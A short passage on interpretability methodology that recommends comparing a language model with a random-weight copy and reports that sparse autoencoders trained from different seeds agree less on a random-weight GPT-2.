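Researchers still need to compare the language model with a random-weight copy to separate what the model learned from structure already in the text. In GPT-2, SAEs trained from different seeds agree far less on the random copy, which is good evidence that training the language model creates many of the directions that SAEs find reliably.
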